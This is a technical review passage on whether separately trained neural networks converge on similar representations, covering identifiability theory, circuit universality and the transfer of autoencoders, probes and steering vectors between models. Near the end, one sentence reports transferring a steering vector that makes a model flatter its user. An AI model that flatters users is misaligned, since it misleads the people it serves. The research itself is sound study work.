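Some decline is inevitable, because a smaller tolerance τ penalises every imperfect match more heavily. More informatively, the rise with capability also flattened for both measures as τ shrank. Local and global agreement differed clearly only at the smallest values of τ. At τ = 0.0001, 89.7% of model pairs were still above chance for nearest neighbours, compared with 40.2% for the tree.

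The two groups' measurements are consistent. Both groups find that more capable networks share more neighbours, while agreement about distances increases much less or not at all. They disagree about what happens across the whole set of inputs when distances are ignored, which Gröger and colleagues did not test. Gröger and colleagues conclude that convergence is local, while You and colleagues conclude that it occurs both locally and across the whole set, but mainly concerns which inputs are linked.

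The tree is only partly global, though, because at least half of its links join an input to its nearest neighbour. Every input has such a link, and two inputs can share one, so there are at least n/2 of them among the tree's n − 1 links. This may be one reason why the tree score correlated so strongly with the nearest-neighbour score (0.968 across the 204 pairs). Scoring only the links between separate clusters, like the one from 1 to 5 in the example, would better test global agreement.

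### An explanation based on linear structure

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* offers a reason why networks might agree on neighbours but not on distances. It builds on the linear representation hypothesis and describes the activation vector for an input X as

f(X) = A(Z(X) ⊙ M(X)) + η

Z(X) is a list of zeros and ones that records which attributes the input has, such as "dog" or "beach". It is the only part that all networks share. M(X) lists the strength a network gives to each attribute, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The columns of A are the attributes' directions, and η is noise.

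Suppose each attribute has its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. One network represents animals and vehicles with a strength of 0.9 and locations with a strength of 0.44, while another uses 0.5 and 0.87. A dog on a beach and a dog on grass share only "dog", so their similarity is 0.9² = 0.81 in the first network and 0.5² = 0.25 in the second. A car on a road shares no attributes with either, so its similarity to both is 0. The dogs are closer to each other than to the car in both networks, but how close they are differs.

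Some inputs would also have different neighbours in the two networks. In the second network, but not the first, the dog on the beach is closer to the cat on the beach than to the dog on grass. So the paper's theorem covers only inputs that share enough attributes, in networks with little noise and nearly perpendicular directions.

The researchers tested the account by training sparse autoencoders on 30 sets of representations from image models, text models and models trained on both. The sparse features usually shared more neighbours across models than the original activations did, especially when one model processed images and the other text. Subtracting each model's average activation also increased agreement for every pair of models.

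The paper disagrees with Gröger and colleagues about why wider models score higher on CKA. It argues that wider layers have room for directions closer to perpendicular, so attributes interfere less and the networks really become more alike. It also questions whether calculations about independent random numbers apply to trained networks, whose activations are highly structured. This objection affects the theory more than the correction, because shuffling uses the networks' actual activations. Both effects could be present, and the correction is meant to remove only the similarity that remains when pictures and captions do not match.

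### Similar representations with little effect on answers

Networks can have similar representations and still behave differently. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) studied 16 language models from eight families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness.

A probe learned to predict from one model's activations whether that model would answer a problem correctly. Applied to a second model's activations, it predicted the second model's success correctly 66% of the time. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time, so the probe transferred only a little information.

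They then removed from the activations the directions that best predicted correctness. This changed only 1.5% of answers, but that test covered only the five problems that all 14 main models could solve. On 224 problems that at least ten models had solved, 5.5% of answers changed. Information about correctness therefore had a small effect on the models' answers, possibly because the probe detects whether a problem is easy. Two models could both encode that without using it to find the answer.

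Other results support this. Models were more similar on problems that most of them got wrong (CKA 0.897) than on those most got right (0.830), although the reverse was true for mathematics. Their layers were also much more similar before the point where a probe could first predict correctness (0.875) than after it (0.274). The models seem to be more alike in how they encode a question than in how they produce an answer.

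These CKA scores are uncorrected, and with only about 200 problems in each of the hard and easy groups and layers 2,000 units wide, independent random numbers would score about 0.9. Chance level should be lower for trained networks, which use their dimensions less evenly, but the scores are still weak evidence of how similar the models are. The difference between hard and easy problems is more credible because it also appeared in the nearest-neighbour scores (0.645 compared with 0.584), where chance level is only about 0.025.

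Surprisingly, untrained models with random weights were more alike than trained ones, with a CKA of 0.864 compared with 0.612. Width alone does not explain this, since the untrained models also shared more nearest neighbours (0.592 compared with 0.435). Even an untrained transformer probably gives similar vectors to texts that share many words. If so, two language models can represent a set of texts similarly without having learned anything about the world. An image and its caption share no pixels or words, so comparisons between image and language models are better evidence of learned similarity.

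### Shared data or a shared world?

At least some of the similarity between separately trained networks almost certainly comes from training on the same documents and images. Usama and Chang cite a 2025 study by Zeyu Li, Emily Wenger and others as evidence that overlap in datasets and tasks makes representations more alike. The strongest image models in the original study may also have had more similar training data than the weakest ones, some of which were trained only on computer-generated images.

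The kind of training data also affects how similar the representations are. CLIP, an image model trained with captions, had representations closer to those of language models than other image models did, but they became somewhat less close after it was fine-tuned on image classification.

Identical files cannot explain all of the agreement, because image models such as DINOv2 learn without captions and still share neighbours with language models after the scores are corrected. Huh and colleagues also made one map of colours from counts of which colours occur close together in small photographs, and another from a language model's activations for 20 colour words. Both maps roughly matched the arrangement of colours in human perception.

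But images and text can also be alike because people choose what to photograph and what to write about. Both include weddings more often than drainpipes, for example. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* found that language models and text-embedding models agreed more about common words than rare ones. The paper attributes this to noise, since models see fewer examples of rare words. The result also means that agreement is greatest for the things people mention most. A philosophical paper, *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), goes further and argues that some of the reported alignment may reflect spurious correlations.

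Current evidence therefore supports a modest amount of convergence that does not depend on shared files, but it cannot show how much of that comes from the world and how much from people's habits in recording it. An experiment could train pairs of models on datasets that overlap completely, by half or not at all, keeping size, architecture and training objective the same. If the corrected scores hardly changed, shared files would not be the main cause. Shared habits could still explain the convergence, because two separate halves of the web describe the same popular subjects.

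Researchers could use simulations to separate the effect of selection habits from the effect of the world itself. In one test, images and text would come from the same simulated world, but with different events selected for each. In another, they would come from two different worlds, with events selected by the same rules. If the networks agreed only when the world was the same, that would be much stronger evidence for the Platonic hypothesis. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) extends the question to networks that predict the effects of actions. These networks suit this kind of test because they can learn in simulators where the true state of the world is known.

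## Do networks that behave alike work alike inside?

Similarity measures and stitching use two networks' activations, whereas identifiability theory, a branch of statistics, studies how far their outputs determine their internal representations. If two networks give the same probabilities for every input, their last-layer representations must be the same up to a linear map, under conditions that many language models meet. If the probabilities are merely close, these representations can be very different. Even identical outputs reveal little about how the networks computed them.

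### The linear identifiability theorem

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, studied models of the form

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ_y' exp(f(x) · g(y'))

Here f(x) is the activation vector just before the output layer, with M numbers, and g(y) is the vector of output weights for the answer y. Their inner product is the logit for y. GPT-2, BERT and most image classifiers have this form. The theorem has three conditions:

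- Both models have this form, with vectors of the same length M.
- Both models give the same probability to every answer for every input.
- The answers are diverse. This means that there are M pairs of answers for which the differences g(y_A) − g(y_B) are linearly independent in both models, so that none of them is a weighted sum of the others.

If the theorem's conditions hold, an invertible matrix A turns one model's activations into the other's for every input. The theorem doesn't restrict the layers before f(x), so the networks can have different depths and architectures.

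The proof compares the probabilities of two answers. In their ratio, the sum in the denominator cancels, and taking the logarithm leaves

log [p(y_A | x) / p(y_B | x)] = (g(y_A) − g(y_B)) · f(x)

The left side is the same for both models, so the right sides must be equal too. Writing this equation for all M pairs, with the differences as the columns of matrices L₁ and L₂, gives

L₁ᵀ f₁(x) = L₂ᵀ f₂(x)

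Diversity makes both matrices invertible, so f₁(x) = (L₁ᵀ)⁻¹ L₂ᵀ f₂(x). The matrices contain only output weights, so the same map works for every x.

For example, suppose the output vectors for cat, fox and car are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) in one model and (1, 1), (0, 2) and (0, 0) in another. If both models give a photograph the logits 4, 2 and 0, the first model's activation vector must be (4, 2) and the second's must be (3, 1). In general, (a, b) in the first model corresponds to (a − b/2, b/2) in the second.

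Without the fox, the first model's second coordinate would have no effect on the output, so that coordinate could encode anything, even a complicated function of the image's brightness. To rule this out, a model with an M-dimensional representation needs at least M + 1 possible answers. The smallest GPT-2 has enough, with 768 dimensions and 50,257 tokens, but an image classifier with 512 units before its ten outputs does not.

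The theorem describes models whose outputs agree perfectly, which real training never achieves. Roeder and colleagues measured how closely trained models approach this ideal, using CCA, which equals 1 when two representations are linearly related. In a network trained to match patches of CIFAR-10 images, the similarity between runs rose with the amount of data and the number of hidden units. They also compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found that the last layers were much more similar than the three earlier layers they tested. Shared training data could explain why the models are similar at all, but it does not obviously explain why their last layers are the most similar.

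### Close outputs, different representations

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that the theorem does not extend to outputs that are close in KL divergence. Two models can have representations that are far from linearly related even when the divergence between their outputs is arbitrarily small.

Their construction permutes the classes. The table shows a small version with four classes and two-dimensional activations. In each model, the output vector for a class has length ρ and points in the same direction as the activations for that class.

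| Photograph | Activations in model 1 | Activations in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Dog | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Car | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Truck | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

No linear map turns model 1's representations into model 2's. The representations of cats and cars point in opposite directions in model 1, and a linear map would keep them opposite, but in model 2 they are at right angles.

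Both models classify every photograph correctly and differ only in the probabilities they give the wrong answers. For a photograph of a cat, model 1 gives "car" the lowest probability, while model 2 gives "dog" the lowest. As ρ grows, all the wrong answers become so improbable that these differences hardly affect the KL divergence, which weights each difference by the answer's probability. The divergence is 0.13 for ρ = 3 and 0.0005 for ρ = 10, although the activations do not change. In a larger version of this test, Nielsen and colleagues reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001 while the mean CCA stayed at about 0.001 or less.

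The difference affects what a linear probe can extract from the activations. In model 1, a linear probe can separate vehicles from animals by checking whether the sum of the two coordinates is negative. In model 2, no linear probe can separate them, because the line segment from cat to dog crosses the one from car to truck.

Ordinary training can also produce equally good models that arrange their classes differently. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with only two dimensions before the output. In one run, the cluster of trucks lay between automobiles and ships, while in another it lay between automobiles and horses. The two models had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18) but a mean CCA of only 0.55. Their outputs were not nearly identical, however, since the KL divergence between them was about 1.1. The two-dimensional layer also forces the clusters into a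 ring, and a wider layer would leave more room for every class to be near similar ones.

### A distance that gives a guarantee

A distance between outputs can guarantee similar representations only if it also counts disagreements about improbable answers. The 2025 paper defined such a distance using the variance of differences in log probability. If this distance is at most ε, a measure of dissimilarity between the representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions. That measure cannot exceed 1, so the guarantee is useful only when ε is below 1/(2M), or about 0.00065 for a model with 768 dimensions. None of the CIFAR-10 models had outputs close enough for the bound to apply. On small synthetic tasks, wider networks had more similar outputs by this measure and also more similar representations.

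A follow-up by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, replaced it with a simpler distance. After subtracting each model's average logit for the input, one takes the mean squared difference between the two models' logits:

d² = E‖u₁(x) − u₂(x)‖²

They proved that

mean CCA ≥ 1 − d² / (M μ)

where μ is the variance of the first model's logits in the weakest of the M directions in which they vary. In the four-class example, d² is 2ρ², so it grows while the KL divergence shrinks. M is 2 and μ is ρ², so the bound is 0 for every ρ and promises nothing.

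A small KL divergence does imply a small logit distance if no answer's probability is below some minimum τ:

d² ≤ (4 log(τ)² / τ) × KL

But this bound is almost useless for a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,257. Even at that value, a KL divergence of 0.001 guarantees only that d² is below about 24,000.

### What a distilled student loses

Most distillation minimises a KL divergence, so a student can imitate its teacher's answers without acquiring its representation. To test this, Nielsen and colleagues trained teachers on computer-generated pictures of birds, each labelled with one of 33 species and one of 33 attributes, such as the colour of the crest. They then trained students on the teacher's species outputs, using either the KL divergence or one of two versions of the logit distance, and used linear probes to predict the attribute from the ten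 activations before the output.

| Model | Species accuracy | Attribute accuracy of the probe | Mean CCA with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% | – |
| Student, KL divergence | 93% | 6% | 0.42 |
| Student, absolute logit difference | 92% | 75% | 0.99 |
| Student, squared logit difference | 92% | 72% | 0.99 |

The student trained on KL divergence was the best at naming species, but the probe did barely better on that student's activations than random guessing, which gives 3%. The results were less extreme on CIFAR-100, where teacher and student were ResNets of different sizes. The mean CCA was 0.52 with KL divergence and about 0.77 with either logit distance.

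On the bird pictures, the students trained on logits also ended up with a lower KL divergence from the teacher, so the other student had matched its teacher less closely. The experiment shows that a student can fail in this way without any sign of it in its task accuracy. It doesn't show that two students with equally good KL scores can differ this much.

Logit matching is not always better, because it also makes the student copy the teacher's noise about unlikely answers, which was a problem for Hinton and colleagues' smallest students. Since distillation at a very high temperature amounts to matching logits, the temperature may affect how much of the teacher's representation a student acquires, as well as how accurate it becomes. Nobody has tested this theory on large language models, as Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge.

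### Before the last layer

Most of what a network computes happens before its last layer, where the linear identifiability theorem does not apply. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, extended part of the theory to earlier layers. They assume that training has fixed the network's final outputs and that the later layers roughly preserve small distances, neither stretching nor shrinking them by more than a factor of 1 + L. Two trained networks' activations at the earlier layer then match after a rotation, reflection or shift, with an error of at most

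ε = c √(2L + L²) Δ

where c and Δ do not depend on the model. If L is 0, the match is exact. But the square root rises steeply, to 0.14 for L = 0.01 and 0.46 for L = 0.1, so even slight distortion weakens the guarantee considerably.

The assumption suits autoencoders, which must reconstruct their input and so cannot discard much of it. It suits classifiers less well, because their later layers are supposed to give nearly the same output for very different photographs of a cat. Nelson and colleagues point out that several common training techniques push networks towards preserving distances, but that how far a real network does so is hard to check.

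Researchers often confuse statistical identifiability with structural identifiability. The first means that repeated training produces the same representation, while the second means that this representation matches the real causes of the data. A network could make the same mistake in every run and so have only statistical identifiability.

Two networks whose representations match perfectly could still use different steps to get from one layer to the next. To find out, researchers have to examine those steps directly.

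### The universality claim

In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues proposed that separately trained networks learn analogous features and circuits, even for different tasks. A circuit is a group of connected units that carries out a computation, such as combining edges into a curve. As evidence, they pointed to curve-detecting units in several image classifiers with different architectures, including AlexNet and InceptionV1. They called the claim speculative because they had examined only a few kinds of unit.

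The strong form of the claim is that networks trained on the same task learn the same features and circuits. The weak form is that their solutions come from a common family but may differ from one network to another. The question is hard to settle with language models because they are complicated, so researchers turned to small networks whose entire calculation they could hope to understand.

### Group operations

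In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks to combine the elements of mathematical groups. One such group consists of all the ways to rearrange five objects. Given two rearrangements, the network must output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

Mathematicians can describe such a group with matrices, by giving every element a matrix ρ so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the networks had discovered this method:

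1. Convert a and b into their matrices.
2. Multiply the matrices to get ρ(ab).
3. Give each possible answer c the logit tr(ρ(ab) ρ(c⁻¹)), the sum of the diagonal entries of the product. This is largest when c = ab.

A group usually has several suitable sets of matrices. Networks from different training runs used different sets and learned them in different orders. The results therefore supported the weak form of universality but not the strong one.

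Even this conclusion depends on understanding the networks correctly. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander and colleagues examined similar networks and explained them differently. In their account, units sort the rearrangements into subsets called cosets, such as all those that move the first object to the third place, and the network combines this information to find the answer. Because two groups of researchers disagreed about the algorithm used by the same kind of network, a claim that two different networks share an algorithm needs strong evidence.

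### The clock and the pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), by Zhong and colleagues, describes two ways networks learn modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 is 2. The experiments used 59 numbers rather than a clock's 12.

Both algorithms first place the numbers on a circle, 30 degrees apart. The number 9 is at 270 degrees, with coordinates (cos 270°, sin 270°) = (0, −1). The number 5 is at 150 degrees, with coordinates (−0.87, 0.5).

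The clock algorithm adds the angles by multiplying coordinates:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

The point (0.5, 0.87) is at 60 degrees, which is the number 2.

The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead, which gives (−0.43, −0.25). This midpoint is at 210 degrees and half as far from the centre as the original points. All pairs that add up to 2 have midpoints on one line through the centre, running from 30 to 210 degrees. For example, the midpoint of 1 and 1 is at 30 degrees, on the other side of the centre. Each possible sum has its own line, so the lines cut the circle into slices like a pizza. The network must treat both ends of a line as the same answer. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU units because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

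The algorithms produce different logits for a candidate answer c. With w as the angle between neighbouring numbers, these are approximately

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Both algorithms' logits are largest for the right answer, but the pizza's logits also depend on the distance between a and b. They are half as large for 9 + 5 as for 1 + 1. If a and b are opposite each other, as with 9 and 3, the midpoint is the centre of the circle and contains no information about the sum. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. The networks compensate by using several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders, so that two numbers nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another.

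Which algorithm a network learns depends partly on its architecture. Multiplying coordinates is easier for a transformer with ordinary attention, while averaging works even if attention gives every token a fixed weight. Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention between these extremes and found that small changes in the training setup could change which algorithm a network learned. Some networks used both at once.

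Comparing the number embeddings would not reveal this difference, because both algorithms start from a circle. Testing accuracy would not reveal it either, because both kinds of network answer correctly. The difference appears only in how the networks calculate the answer from the embeddings and in how the confidence of their answers varies with a − b.

Whether this counts as a failure of universality depends on how abstractly we describe the networks. McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both solutions are versions of one abstract algorithm, in which groups of units each narrow down the possible answers and the network combines their results. This description applies to more networks because it omits how each unit reaches its result. But predicting which sums a particular network will answer with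 the lowest confidence still requires knowing whether it uses the clock or the pizza solution.

### Matching neurons in language models

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compares GPT-2 models that differ only in their random starting weights. The researchers ran 100 million tokens through the models and calculated the correlation between every neuron in one model and every neuron in the others. Only 1% to 5% of neurons had a close counterpart in all the other models.

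These universal neurons usually had a clear function. Some responded to a particular letter, position in the text or subject. Others made a set of next tokens more or less likely, or adjusted the model's overall confidence. If universal neurons are unusually easy to interpret, the remaining 95% or more of neurons might be arbitrary mixtures of functions.

Researchers at Anthropic and at the interpretability company Goodfire challenged that view in late 2026. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and only 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He argues that neurons often seem to mix functions because they start with one function and build outwards from it during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

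Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested whether neurons can be described well enough to predict their responses. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward blocks. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and another model used it to judge whether the neuron would respond to a passage. These judgments were right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, a fairly easy comparison. The descriptions also made it possible to write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

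Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with feed-forward neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. They also describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that adds the name "John" in text about both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has the same effect on the output in both cases, though someone who looked only at the texts that activate it might think it had two unrelated functions.

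Some of this clarity may come from the choice of model. Tigges and colleagues found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%, but they left out one block that processes every token. inneratom-ai calculates that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons when that block is counted. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because each expert received only certain kinds of token. The neurons looked almost as selective when the tokens were sorted with a standard clustering method instead.

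A neuron can be easy to interpret without having a counterpart in another network. None of these late-2026 results comes from matching neurons between separately trained language models, so they do not contradict Gurnee and colleagues' figure, but they do suggest why it is so low. Cammarata trained versions of an image classifier across a 300-fold range of sizes. Small versions had a single neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars.

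One network might have a general car neuron, while another divides the same texts equally among four more specific neurons. If few texts are about cars, the correlation between the general neuron and each specific one is only about 0.5, even though the four together match it perfectly. Networks of the same size might also divide concepts differently, in which case a search for one-to-one matches would underestimate how much they have in common. Comparing each neuron with small groups of neurons in the other network would test this explanation.

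### Transformers and Mamba

Comparing two transformers cannot show whether a mechanism depends on the transformer architecture. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) therefore compared a small transformer with a recurrent Mamba model. They trained sparse autoencoders on both and, for each feature in one model, looked for the feature in the other whose activations correlated with it most strongly. Most features had a similar counterpart.

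Wang and colleagues also compared how the models continue repeated text. If "Harry Potter" appears early in a passage, a language model should predict "Potter" when "Harry" appears again. In a transformer, an early attention head records at "Potter" that the preceding token was "Harry". When "Harry" appears again, a later head uses that record to locate "Potter" and copy it. This is called an induction circuit. Mamba has no attention heads, but they found a circuit in it with an analogous structure. However, Mamba wrote information about a token into its state one position later, when it processed the next token. They found no such delay in the transformer.

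This is some of the best evidence that mechanisms can recur across architectures, though both models were small and were trained on the same text dataset. Induction may also be an unusually favourable case, because there are few simple ways to continue a repeated phrase. Modular addition, by contrast, has at least two good solutions, and the architecture helped determine which one the network learned.

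Researchers have found that networks are more alike in the features they encode and the general kinds of algorithm they use than in the exact algorithm or the neurons and layers that carry it out. When researchers find a circuit in one model, they can reasonably guess that another model has it too, but they still have to locate it there and check that it works the same way.

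## Can a feature found in one network be used in another?

Researchers who have found a feature in one model usually have to search for it again in another. A map between the two models' activations could make the second search unnecessary. Researchers have used such maps to transfer sparse autoencoders and probes, which describe what a network encodes, and steering vectors, which control what it does. Transferring these tools does not necessarily give the receiving network a new ability.

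### Two maps between residual streams

In work presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, Chen and colleagues trained two affine maps between a small language model A and a larger model B:

T_up(h_A) = h_A P_up + b_up

T_down(h_B) = h_B P_down + b_down

Here h_A is A's residual stream at one layer, and h_B is B's residual stream at the layer that correlates with it most strongly. For each token, the loss is

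L = ‖T_up(h_A) − h_B‖² + ‖T_down(h_B) − h_A‖² + α‖T_down(T_up(h_A)) − h_A‖² + α‖T_up(T_down(h_B)) − h_B‖²

with each squared distance averaged over the coordinates. The first two terms train each map to predict the other model's activations for the same text, as in direct matching. The last two are an inversion penalty, which trains the maps to undo each other. Chen and colleagues set α to 1.

They tested the maps by stitching the models together in both directions. The table shows the next-token prediction loss. The percentages compare each combination with the model that supplied its late layers.

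| Pair | Small model alone | Large model alone | Small into large | Large into small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 (+27%) | 4.21 (+17%) |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 (+11%) | 3.35 (+9.1%) |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 (+39%) | 2.73 (+8.3%) |

Chen and colleagues describe these losses as close to those of the original models. That is fair for GPT-2, where small into medium did about as well as the small model alone, but Gemma 2B into 9B did worse than either model alone. Its loss was 0.92 higher than Gemma 9B's, so it typically gave the correct token only about 40% of the probability that Gemma 9B did.

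Mapping the small model's activations into the large model's space and back raised the small model's loss by less than 1% in all three pairs. The map into the large model's space therefore preserves nearly all the information the small model uses, but the large model's late layers can't fully use it.

### Rewriting a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder trained on A can also process B's activations if one maps them down to A first and maps the result back up. Everything except the nonlinearity σ is affine, so the maps can be absorbed into the SAE's own weights:

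T_up(SAE(T_down(h_B)))

= [σ((h_B P_down + b_down) W_e + b_e) W_d + b_d] P_up + b_up

= σ(h_B P_down W_e + b_down W_e + b_e) W_d P_up + b_d P_up + b_up

The last line is an ordinary SAE for model B, with the weights

W_e′ = P_down W_e

b_e′ = b_down W_e + b_e

W_d′ = W_d P_up

b_d′ = b_d P_up + b_up

Suppose A's stream is a single number and B's has two, P_up is the row (1, 2), P_down is the column (0.2, 0.4), and there are no biases. If an SAE feature in A has encoder and decoder weights of 1, its transferred version in B has encoder weights (0.2, 0.4) and decoder direction (1, 2). For the activation (3, 6), the encoder computes 0.6 + 2.4 = 3 and the decoder returns (3, 6). For (2, −1), the encoder computes 0, so the SAE reconstructs none of this activation. Likewise, a transferred SAE can cover only as many dimensions of the larger model as the smaller model has.

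This is one reason the transferred SAEs reconstructed activations poorly. For Pythia, the share of variance they did not explain rose from 17% in the small model to 52% in the large one. It rose from 11% to 39% for GPT-2 and from 21% to 42% for Gemma.

Transferred SAE weights were more useful as a starting point for further training. On Pythia 160M, an SAE that started from them reached about 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% less computation than one that started from random weights. This comparison includes the computation used to train the maps but not the computation used to train the small model's SAE. Chen and colleagues estimate that a full training run for the small model's SAE takes 8.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, more than the 6 × 10¹⁶ in half a run for the larger model's SAE. The method therefore saves computation only for someone who already has the small SAE or wants both.

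An SAE may need no map to work on a fine-tuned version of its model, because fine-tuning usually leaves the coordinates nearly unchanged. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 report by Kissane and others that SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models. How well an SAE transfers depends on how much fine-tuning changes the activations. An SAE for Mistral-7B still worked reasonably well on a version fine-tuned for mathematics, whose activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the base model's. An SAE for Gemma 2B did much worse on a version fine-tuned to write Python, where the similarity was only 0.67. The Gemma version had also been through an extra round of fine-tuning, so the comparison is not controlled.

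### Probes and steering vectors within a family

To use a small model's probe on a large model, one maps the large model's activations into the small model's activation space and applies the probe there. For a linear probe w, this is the same as using the probe P_down w in the large model, apart from a constant. Chen and colleagues moved probes from Pythia 70M to Pythia 160M for eight yes-or-no classification tasks. On average, the ordinary linear probes they moved were about as accurate as probes trained on the larger model. Probes that used only a few SAE features beat probes that used random features on most tasks, but did badly on programming code and on identifying languages until the researchers retrained them.

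Steering vectors go through the upward map without its bias, because a steering vector v is the difference between two activations, h + v and h. Subtracting their mapped versions cancels the bias and leaves vP_up.

For a test of steering, Chen and colleagues made Gemma models answer English prompts in 20 other European languages:

1. Calculate the average difference between a model's activations for text in the target language and for the English translation. This is the steering vector.
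2. Map it into the other model.
3. While the receiving model writes, set the component of its activations along the vector to the average value for text in the target language.
4. Count how many of 163 answers are in that language.

Without steering, at most 1% of answers were in the target language. The table gives the results for seven languages.

| Language | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
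|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 79% | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 74% | 69% | 80% | 69% |
| French | 83% | 77% | 9% | 69% |
| Portuguese | 76% | 63% | 9% | 62% |
| Swedish | 69% | 48% | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 85% | 48% | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 42% | 2% | 55% | 0% |

Transfer worked almost perfectly for German and failed completely for Czech. In French, Portuguese, Italian and Dutch, the small model's vector steered the large model, Gemma 9B, far better than the large model's own vector did. Gemma 9B could evidently answer in French, but the usual calculation had not produced a good vector for steering it to do so. A pre-existing vector in the receiving model therefore doesn't always set an upper limit on how well a transferred one can work.

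Languages that were more common in the web text used to train the maps generally transferred better, probably because errors on rare languages hardly affected the training loss. Similarly, vectors for following formatting instructions transferred poorly. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because the vectors came from special chat tokens that were absent from the maps' training text.

Frequency may also explain which SAE features transferred best. Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping the grammar but replacing the content with something unrelated. They called a feature structural if it was active in every version and semantic if it was active in only some. One structural feature, for example, responds to the last comma in a list. Between the GPT-2 models, structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic ones tended to transfer either very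 well or very badly. Structural features are active more often, so preserving them contributes more to the maps' accuracy.

All of these pairs come from a single model family, with the same tokenizer and training data. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, make this a condition of their claim that an affine map can connect two models' representations. They propose that each model stores a lower-dimensional version of the same large set of features. They also steered Gemma 9B with vectors from Gemma 2B. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) moved steering vectors between sizes of Llama 3 and between sizes of GPT-2, using a simpler map fitted only to each model's input token embeddings. None of these experiments shows whether a map would work between models that different companies trained on different data.

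### Transfer between unrelated families

In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) trained maps for all 42 ordered pairs of seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Their method, MATCHA, rebuilds each layer of the receiving model from a weighted mixture of the other model's layers. It calculates the weights separately for each prompt, then converts the mixture with a matrix and a small nonlinear network.

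When the maps were tested on 300 new prompts, the receiving model's real activation nearest to a mapped activation belonged to the right prompt 81% to 85% of the time. Using only the best source layer for each target layer gave worse results, so the models' layers don't seem to correspond one to one. MATCHA had its largest advantage over pairing layers by relative depth when the models came from different families. Pairs that included Gemma were consistently harder to align.

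Probes transferred less well than these matches might suggest. Sudakov and colleagues trained a probe on one model to detect wrong answers to trivia questions, then applied it to mapped activations from another. They measured its AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen right one. Chance is 0.5, and the average was 0.66 to 0.69, depending on which model was larger. Pairing layers by depth gave 0.65 to 0.66. These averages cover model pairs from the same family and from different families, so transfer between families may be worse.

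Steering can work even when a mapped vector doesn't closely match the receiving model's own. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) moved emotion vectors between models that accept images and text. A map trained on neutral faces gave cosine similarities of 0.64 to 0.72 between the mapped vectors and the receiving model's own. Adding and subtracting the mapped vectors had opposite effects, as it should. In four pairings with the model Ministral-3, emotion vectors calculated from text and mapped with maps trained on images had similarities of only 0.18 to 0.29, but still steered in both directions. These similarities are low but far above chance, because two random vectors with thousands of coordinates are almost always nearly perpendicular.

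Mapping did not help between Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. Their vectors already corresponded without it, probably because most InternVL3.5 models are built on Qwen3 language models. Jiralerspong and Bricken transferred a steering vector between the Llama and Qwen families without training a direct map. The vector makes a model flatter its user, and they transferred it using a dictionary of features shared by both families.

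### Translation without paired examples

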